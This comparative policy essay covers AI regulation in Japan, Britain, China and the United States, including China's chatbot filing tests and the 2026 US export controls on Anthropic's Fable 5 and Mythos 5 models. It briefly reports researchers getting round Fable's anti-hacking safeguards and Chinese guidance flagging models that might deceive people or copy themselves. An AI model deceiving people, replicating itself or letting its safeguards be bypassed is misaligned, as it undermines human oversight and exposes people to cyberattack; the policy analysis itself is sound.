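On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, knocking out almost all its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, with the power to demand documents. It interviewed more than 1,100 people. In its July 2012 report, Kurokawa called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster", and the commission blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO.

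The nuclear safety agency belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. By 2006 the agency and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off the plant's electricity, but the agency left the company to decide when to act. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The company put off building defences and told the agency about the figure only four days before the disaster.

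An episode from 1993 shows how confused the roles of regulator and operator had become. The Nuclear Safety Commission, another government body, was considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, and it asked the operators to write the explanation of why they did not need to. Kurokawa's commission got evidence of such dealings only by using its legal powers, after the safety agency failed to answer several requests.

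Kurokawa's preface to the English edition attributed the Fukushima disaster partly to Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected in the *Financial Times* that blaming culture excused the people who had made the decisions. What happened at the Onagawa plant supports his objection. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and had the same national regulator, but its operator had built it almost 15 metres above sea level, and it shut down safely. Informal regulation had left a vital safety decision to each company, and Fukushima Daiichi's operator made a bad one.

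Capture also happens outside Japan. The American agency that supervised offshore drilling was notoriously close to oil companies before the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, despite the country's adversarial style of regulation. Japan's nuclear agency was captured even though it had far more legal power than the British AI Security Institute has, so giving the institute power to demand models would not be enough to protect it.

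Ayres and Braithwaite proposed bringing in a public-interest group as a third party, which would see the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations and be able to bring its own enforcement case. Sweden's workplace safety delegates did something similar inside factories. After Fukushima, Japan instead moved nuclear regulation to a new authority outside the industry ministry, with stricter binding standards.

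Some of the conditions for regulatory capture exist in AI. Japan's industry ministry, which housed the failed nuclear agency, now oversees the body that hosts the country's AI Safety Institute. South Korea's science ministry both promotes the AI industry and enforces the AI Basic Act. The British government has courted companies whose models its own institute tests, signing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their products in public services. Burnham told MPs that his four principles had come partly from conversations with the leading developers.

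None of this proves that a company has improperly influenced a safety finding. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier" while British ministers were still defending voluntary testing, which does not look like a regulator giving in to industry. But the British institute keeps much of its work private, so outsiders would struggle to notice if it softened a report to preserve its access. At the November hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Parliament can question ministers about such decisions, but a company that shares information voluntarily can usually decide what the public sees.

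### The case for informality

Defenders of this style argue that formal rules can't keep up with AI. The British institute reported on the first Mythos model within days of its announcement, and it can change a test as soon as its staff think of a better one. The first technical standard for the EU's AI Act, by contrast, took more than three years. Japan issued voluntary AI guidelines for business in April 2024 and revised them within a year. Companies may also speak more openly to testers who can't punish them, which matters when officials are still learning what can go wrong.

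Some of this speed comes from the staff's skill more than from the lack of a statute. South Korea's science ministry can update much of its regime by decree or guidance, and even the EU revises parts of its rules without a new law. Informality also lets companies change their behaviour quickly. The British institute obtained new models without legislation, and in September 2026 companies needed no legislation to stop providing them.

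Parliament could pass a short statute requiring developers to provide their most capable models to the institute before release and to report serious incidents, while the institute continued to choose its own tests. This would address two of the gaps the Commons committee identified. The government would still have to be willing to risk losing access to a model if the developer or the US government refused to comply.

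## China: administrative direction by the party-state

In China, a company can't open a chatbot to the public until the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has accepted its paperwork and test results, whereas Britain's testers see a new model only if its developer agrees. The CAC can also order a service to stop, and courts, legislators and opposition parties limit it far less than they limit regulators elsewhere. Kagan's types only partly describe this system because he drew them mainly from democracies.

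### Where Kagan's table fits

Expert or political judgment comes closest to describing China's approach. Authority runs from the top down. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, explains that local regulations are invalid if they contradict national ones, so China has little of the American argument over whether federal law should override state law. Officials also have wide discretion, because many duties are too vague for a company to know whether it has met them. For example, a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news or video app, requires companies to "actively transmit positive energy". *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cites this as an example of a provision too vague to enforce.

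But Kagan's table is based on the assumption that someone outside an agency can take away its discretion. In a democracy, the legislature can rewrite the agency's powers and a court can overturn its decisions. In China, the Communist Party leads the legislature, the ministries and the courts. The CAC is also the office of a party commission, so the same officials act for the party and the state. A 1989 law lets companies sue government agencies, but China's large technology companies rarely challenge a major regulator in court.

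Courts matter more in private disputes than in challenges to regulators. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, because its service had generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman without permission. Copyright owners can therefore win damages from an AI company, much as in the United States, but the company has little hope of overturning a decision by the CAC.

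China's leader, Xi Jinping, sets the general direction for AI regulation, and no rule will contradict his expressed wishes, but many provisions come from scholars and think tanks. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher, traced the rules' origins in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) and found no sign that Xi had managed them in detail.

### How the 2023 rules on generative AI changed

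Sheehan describes Chinese rule-making as a "policy funnel" with four layers. A change in technology or society creates a problem, and party ideology and Xi's priorities determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue about solutions, and competing ministries turn some of their ideas into rules, though a proposal can move back and forth between the layers. For example, the technology company Tencent popularised the neutral term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes", and the CAC used it in a 2022 regulation. Reporters and academics documented the dangerous schedules of food-delivery workers, which helped get protections for those workers into the rules on recommendation algorithms.

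The CAC completed the deep synthesis regulation on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The regulation already covered most AI-generated text and images, but officials thought it inadequate for chatbots and published a new draft on 11 April 2023. The public had until 10 May to comment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The draft made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, which may be impossible when the data includes millions of web pages.

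Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes. Baidu, which had recently released a limited version of its chatbot Ernie Bot, lobbied quietly for a softer text. The final version, the Interim Measures, appeared in July and took effect on 15 August.

| | April 2023 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
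| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt if the public can't use the service |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension of the service |

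The final text reflected many of the experts' suggestions, but these may not have been decisive, because the government had its own reasons to soften the rules. The Carnegie Endowment notes that economic growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and that youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. ChatGPT had also shown that Chinese developers were behind. The order of signatures is one sign of a ministry's influence in China, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, signed the final measures directly after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies.

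A 2026 regulation on AI companions changed in a similar way between draft and final text. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, compares the two versions. The December 2025 draft required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user talked about suicide. The final version, published in April, requires the company to provide help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. But the CAC and its partner agencies made the rules for children stricter, and banned companies from offering minors a virtual partner or family member.

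This bargaining resembles consensual regulation, except that Chinese companies can't insist on taking part, and the party can end the discussion whenever it wants.

### Registering a public model

China introduced its algorithm registry with the 2021 regulation and has reused it in later ones. Companies must register any algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They tell the CAC how they trained it and what data they used, and they assess its security themselves. The public can see only a limited version of the filing. Sheehan reports that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, because each algorithm needed its own.

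A chatbot or image generator for the public needs a separate filing under the Interim Measures. The company sends the CAC's provincial office a security assessment, details of its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials test the model themselves and pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision. The procedure is officially a filing, but it works like a licence because the company can't launch until the CAC accepts it.

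The tests follow requirements from TC260, a standards committee that works closely with the CAC. The February 2024 version, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks, including threats to the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 questions.

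Another test requires the model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer. A developer could easily pass that test with a model that avoided politics altogether, so the model must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless questions about subjects such as China's political system and history.

China's system is the closest of the six governments' to the approval regulation that Carpenter and Ezell described, because the regulator can block a product that fails a settled test. But the test mainly measures whether the model says forbidden things. The 2024 requirements told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but set no pass mark for any of these.

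The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment sees the increase as a sign that officials had grown more confident about controlling what models generate. Part of the increase may reflect a larger number of applicants, but this is hard to check because the CAC doesn't publish how many it turns down.

The filing rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a powerful model internally without filing, as it can under the EU's AI Act. The rules also do not clearly cover a company that publishes a model's weights for download.

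### Labels, ethics reviews and frontier risks

Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content with both a notice that users can see or hear and a hidden label in the file's metadata that software can detect. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it.

An amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. This puts AI safety into a national statute, but the commitments bind the government and add no specific duties for developers.

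The ethics review rules that the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued in April 2026 require universities, research institutes and companies to have an ethics committee review AI projects before they begin. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. Unlike the Interim Measures, these rules apply inside a laboratory, before there is any product. Their effect depends partly on standards that were still being prepared that spring, including those for ethics committees and risk assessment.

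China's most detailed text on frontier risks is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The second version, from September 2025, warned of people losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis. It also sorted AI risks into five levels, from low to "extremely serious", as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports. A third version followed in September 2026. The framework is technical guidance, so it does not itself penalize companies that ignore it.

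Xi also referred to AI "loss of control" in a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference. DigiChina's *Forum*, from a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, calls this his first known mention of the risk specifically in connection with AI. It adds that he may not have meant what AI safety researchers mean by the phrase.

Chinese developers therefore need official clearance for a public chatbot, which Californian developers do not need. But the Chinese documents on catastrophic risks are mostly advice, while California's disclosure and reporting duties are law.

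A general AI law could change this. In June 2023 China's cabinet, the State Council, announced plans for one. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* reported that a first draft was expected in late 2024. The government then postponed the law and continued to regulate one use of AI at a time. Legal scholars have published several model laws, from a 13-page statement of principles to texts of around 30 pages. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe".

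The NDRC then promised in July to speed up work on the law, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that on 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said work would speed up on "basic, comprehensive" legislation and on safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, but gave no date.

### Zhang's account of leniency and crackdown

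Written rules show only part of how China treats its technology companies, because enforcement can change suddenly while the rules stay the same. The legal scholar Angela Zhang tried to explain these changes in her book *High Wire* (2024). She says in Tech Policy Press's *How China Regulates Tech* that she wanted a framework that would hold up better than an analysis of the law alone. Her "dynamic pyramid model" has three features: hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

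Because the system is hierarchical, agencies look to the top leaders, who can't follow every industry closely. While the leaders want growth, an agency has little reason to confront a successful company, so problems accumulate. Once the leaders show displeasure, agencies compete to prove their loyalty and all act at once, which makes regulation volatile. The system is also fragile, because few people can restrain the agencies when they go too far. The leaders usually ease off only after the damage to the economy becomes obvious.

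Zhang's main example is the campaign against internet platforms from 2020 to 2022. For years, officials had let companies such as Alibaba grow with little interference. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the world's largest up to that time. Sheehan lists the halt among the decisions that Xi made himself.

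Other agencies soon joined in. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. In July the CAC began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares started trading in New York, then ordered app stores to remove its main app. The government also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed much of a large industry within months. When the economy weakened in 2022, the leaders promised renewed support for platform companies, and the campaign gradually ended.

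The Carnegie Endowment attributes the same history to changes in the party's confidence, arguing that the party tightens control when it thinks China is strong and loosens it when China seems to be falling behind. The crackdown came when Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition and the economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021. ChatGPT and the economic slowdown then led to the softer rules of 2023. Since the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025, the signals have conflicted, because the AI companies look strong while the wider economy is weak.

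Both explanations fit the platform campaign, but that is only one full cycle, and the scholars already knew the outcome when they explained it. AI rule-making has been steadier than either explanation might suggest. In both lenient and strict periods, the government issued major AI rules (in 2021, 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026) and published drafts of many of them first. The cycle may describe how hard officials press companies better than how they write rules.

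Zhang thinks regulators have been lenient with AI to give Chinese companies a "competitive advantage over their American and European counterparts" (quoted in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*). If she is right about the cycle, AI developers can't count on that leniency to last. A crackdown might not make their models safer, either, since Ma's speech and Didi's listing had little to do with product safety.

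### What Beijing and outsiders don't see

A hierarchy depends on junior officials to report problems, and they may suffer for doing so. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to the national authorities. When doctors in Wuhan began seeing a new form of pneumonia in December 2019, local officials kept control of the reports, and the system did not promptly warn Beijing. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had alerted his colleagues. On 20 January 2020 the national authorities publicly confirmed that the disease was spreading between people. Three days later they locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

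An AI company that discovers a dangerous fault in an important model might also be afraid to report it, and so might the officials who approved the model. There is little direct evidence from AI. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a forum post about how AI treaties might fail in China, notes a lack of research on where Chinese AI governance could go wrong.

Local officials also have goals that compete with safety. The State Council wants AI devices and agents to reach at least 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Liaoning province plans an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion, by 2027. Ambitious officials can show Beijing a new data centre, but they have no way to show that they prevented an accident. Provincial governments compete for AI companies while the CAC's provincial offices carry out the first check on those companies' models.

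The Chinese state sometimes also owns part of the companies it oversees. Jernite and colleagues report that the city of Hefei holds 36.8 per cent of CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips. Such ownership creates a conflict of interest similar to the one Japan's industry ministry had when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

Industrial policy also favours publishing model weights, which lets Chinese developers build on one another's work. Jernite and colleagues counted twelve Chinese organisations that had trained a model with at least 500 billion weights by September 2026, and all twelve had published at least one such model. Only six American developers had trained a model that large, and two of them had published weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (August 2026) reported that Chinese labs were making their open models better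 at cyber tasks while some American labs delayed releases over security risks. The Chinese developer Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws and presented this as a benefit to defenders, though attackers can use the same models to look for flaws.

Some Chinese developers have been more cautious. AI Safety in China reported that Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that Moonshot limited the hacking ability of its Kimi model. The newsletter also concluded that draft export controls from October 2026 would not stop developers from publishing weights.

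Published weights let outsiders test a finished model. The American government's AI testing centre has assessed Chinese models, and Concordia AI runs a public platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that its risk measures had risen severalfold. Outsiders can therefore test many Chinese models more thoroughly than the closed models of American companies.

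Outsiders can find out much less about what happens before a model's release than after it. The CAC keeps most of each filing secret, and Chinese journalists can't investigate the regulator freely. In an online discussion of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, one participant passed on an anonymous claim that DeepSeek privately tests its models for dangerous abilities, but thought it less than 20 per cent likely that the company runs the best available tests. Neither the claim nor the estimate is good evidence, and outsiders wouldn't need them if the law required companies to publish test results.

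### Speed and revision

The best argument for the Chinese approach is its speed. The Interim Measures took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT appeared, and China's rules on AI companions took effect about seven months after the first draft. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

Chinese officials also correct their rules readily. When the deep synthesis regulation proved inadequate, they wrote another within months instead of reopening a long statute. They also learn from each attempt. Sheehan reports that in early meetings about the algorithm registry, CAC staff understood so little technical detail that company representatives had to explain it with metaphors. By 2024 the CAC had a filing system, numerical tests and specialised teams to audit models.

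Regulating one use at a time has disadvantages. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* warns that new kinds of AI can appear before any rule covers them, and that companies may have to deal with several poorly coordinated departments. Companies also have less certainty when officials can change the rules so easily.

How quickly China regulates an AI risk depends on how urgent the party considers it. Officials needed only months to regulate chatbots that might say forbidden things. They have published three versions of a framework on catastrophic risks in two years, but have not required developers to test for those risks before release. The CAC already has the power to block a launch, so it could probably add such a test to its filing requirements without waiting for a general AI law. The requirement would not cover models that companies use only internally, and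 perhaps not those whose weights they publish without offering a service in China.

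## When national security overrides the usual style

On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter that took two of the world's most capable AI models out of use. He needed no new statute, and no judge reviewed the decision first. American regulation of AI still includes the lawsuits, state laws and congressional deadlock we would expect from Kagan's argument. But in 2026 a few federal officials, using their own discretion, had the most influence over when the strongest models reached the public.

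### From a cancelled signing to an export ban

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April alarmed officials because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House drafted an executive order asking developers to show it such models before release. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a draft that asked for access up to 90 days before release. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing. He reportedly worried that the order would hold back American companies in competing with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

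Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, cut the period to 30 days. Under the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as permission to create a licensing system. It also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order does not specify what might happen to a company that declines to take part.

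On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to block its use for hacking, and gave Mythos 5 to a limited group. Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Three days after the release, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly single out foreign users, so it switched off both models for everyone.

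Lutnick relented in two stages. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had promised in return to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with officials on future releases. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

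On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its upcoming model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 companies the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials cleared a general release on 7 July, and the public got the model two days later.

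### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. This was a reasonable fear about a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software. Fable was already public, so a rule that took months to write would have come too late.

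Officials also blamed Anthropic's behaviour. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official said the company had not taken officials' concerns seriously. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic in advance that Fable would be the first test of the new order. A source close to the company said instead that officials gave no details on their first call and asked Anthropic to remove the model within 90 minutes.

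Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the bypass and said it had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. But the company also supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. Outsiders can't tell who was right about the danger, because the government has not published its evidence.

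In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that a private letter of this kind did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets. According to S&P Global (2026), a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

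That answer explains why a voluntary system can work better in Washington than in London. In Scholz's terms, an American developer has far more to lose by angering its own government, since Lutnick had just shown he could take away a company's newest product within hours.

### An unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review, and they finished on time. On 4 August the White House discussed the resulting framework with selected companies but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed at the meetings, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration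 take part, so no single agency is responsible for the result.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This limits what it can do for security, since a foreign intelligence service can run an open model on its own computers without permission. The exclusion makes more sense if the closed American models stay well ahead of the open ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Smaller developers were less happy. Nolan (2026) relayed critics' concern that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework. It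 had not done so by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House's September request to keep new models from the British institute suggests that it could at least delay such sharing.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers this system worse in some ways than an FDA for AI, which it also opposes. A drug company can find out what evidence the FDA requires, read the reasons for a decision and contest it. Nobody outside the government knew what had made Fable too dangerous to release or what made it safe three weeks later. Anthropic had no formal way to appeal and had to negotiate in private. Cato warned that officials could use the same secrecy to punish companies they dislike.

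Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist. Without published reasons, Anthropic's competitors and investors can't rule out that Lutnick acted out of spite, although officials also restricted OpenAI, which had no such dispute.

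The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes much the same complaint from the left. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It calls on Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model but require disclosure and give companies access to the courts. Lutnick made the term "voluntary" harder to defend when he announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

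### Is using a chatbot an export?

The letter was legally vulnerable. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters telling them they need a licence, for example to sell chipmaking equipment to a particular Chinese customer. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a specified group of countries, so it does little to explain a ban on a Canadian law firm.

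It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable's users receive answers to their requests, but never the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with the rules on ordinary software, under which showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but giving them the finished program doesn't, even though a skilled engineer could work backwards from it to the code. The government could argue that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers, but the essay found the legal basis for the letter uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had issued three opinions since 2009 treating remote use of software as outside its export rules. Congress was considering a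 bill to give the department power over such use.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented the company, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the case after the controls ended. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court, but it responded to the export letter by negotiating. This fits Parrillo's finding that American companies seldom sue a regulator they expect to deal with indefinitely. Anthropic would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model, and even a quick lawsuit might have taken longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

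### Courts and security before AI

The lack of a court ruling was less unusual for the United States than it looks. Congress usually lets companies challenge regulators, but it has limited challenges to export decisions because a public hearing might reveal secrets and delay might help an enemy. The 2018 law behind Lutnick's letter exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge an agency. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers, but it has fewer grounds for a challenge than the opponents of the Oakland dredging had.

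Officials can also end a case by giving the plaintiff what it wants. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed an arms exporter's appeal as moot because the State Department had stopped refusing its licence applications. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), heard in the Western District of Texas, the government made the same argument about computer files for 3D-printed guns, whose export it no longer regulated under its arms rules. Judges can still hear such a case if officials could easily resume the challenged conduct. Legion might have won on that point, since Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

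Export control therefore already fell under expert or political judgment in Kagan's table, and Lutnick extended it to AI models. Earlier letters had mostly affected specialised equipment and particular foreign buyers, whereas this one removed a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### The encryption precedent

The government had tried to restrict mass-market software once before, with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department treated most strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide from American intelligence.

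In practice, companies could easily export only weak encryption. A key of 40 binary digits has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values, and each extra digit doubles that number. A 56-digit key is therefore 65,536 (2^16) times harder to find by trying every possibility. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-digit key in 56 hours. At that rate, a comparable search for a 40-digit key would take about three seconds.

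Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that a program's source code is a form of expression, so requiring official permission to publish it violated the First Amendment. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed in 1996. President Clinton had by then decided to transfer most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 Patel ruled against that department's regulations as well. A federal appeals court upheld her in May 1999 by two votes to one.

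Other judges deferred to the government. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a book on encryption and a disk containing the book's programs. The State Department allowed the book but not the disk. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed his case, partly because Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items officials put on the munitions list. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption code on his website, lost at trial in 1998 and won on appeal only in April 2000.

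In September 1999, four months after Bernstein won on appeal, the government announced that it would relax its controls on encryption exports. New rules followed in January 2000. They let companies sell ordinary encryption products abroad after a single technical review, and let anyone publish source code online if they notified the government. The appeals court had withdrawn its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but it sent the case back to Patel after the rules changed. She dismissed it in 2003, when the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

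The lawsuits helped, because they threatened to leave the government with no enforceable rule on source code, but they were probably not the main cause. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and American software companies complained that they were losing customers. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so the controls no longer kept the technology from foreigners. More than half of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to relax the controls.

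This precedent partly supports Kagan. Americans took a security policy to court, and some judges were willing to rule against it. But adversarial legalism took years to have an effect, and commercial pressure was growing at the same time. The restrictions on Fable ended before either process had got far.

Bernstein's argument may also help an AI company less than it helped him. He wanted to publish source code that other programmers could read and discuss, while Anthropic was selling access to a service and keeping its weights secret. A developer that publishes its weights would be closer to his position, though a judge might doubt that billions of numbers communicate ideas the way source code does. The White House has avoided a direct test of this question by excluding open models from the framework.

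### Security in Britain, Europe and China

Britain has given security more weight without giving officials much more power. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But testing remained voluntary, and the British style of regulation stayed the same.

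The European Commission is less able to override its usual procedures for security reasons. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission reached an agreement on access to Mythos. Bargaining had a practical advantage over using its legal powers, because the Commission can fine Anthropic but can't exempt it from American export law. Under Lutnick's June letter, showing the model to a European official would have required an American licence.

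On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable and listed preventing misuse among its aims.

| | US letter of 12 June | China's October draft |
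|---|---|---|
| Form | Private letter to one company | Public list of technologies |
| Foreigners using a model remotely | Needed a licence | Not covered if they use a website, app or programming interface |
| Published weights | Not at issue, since both models were closed | Exempt if already public; simpler licensing for other open-source exports |
| Effect | Immediate; withdrawn after 18 days | Companies must register exports in advance until a final list takes effect |

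On paper, the Chinese draft is more predictable than the American letter because a company can check the list to see which activities are exempt, but the difference may be smaller in practice. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the registration duty applies before the list is final, and a company that disagrees with the ministry has little chance of winning in court.

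China has also used such a list in a specific dispute. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China's commerce ministry added recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell the app's recommendation algorithm. Security controls require less of a change in China than in the United States because Chinese officials already have wide discretion over AI at home.

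### What makes an override likely, and what ends it

Governments are most likely to treat an AI model as a security matter when it has an obvious use for a foreign military or intelligence service. Hacking ability qualifies, and so would detailed help with biological weapons. Emotional dependence on chatbots also harms people, but courts and state legislatures have dealt with it, as is usual in the United States.

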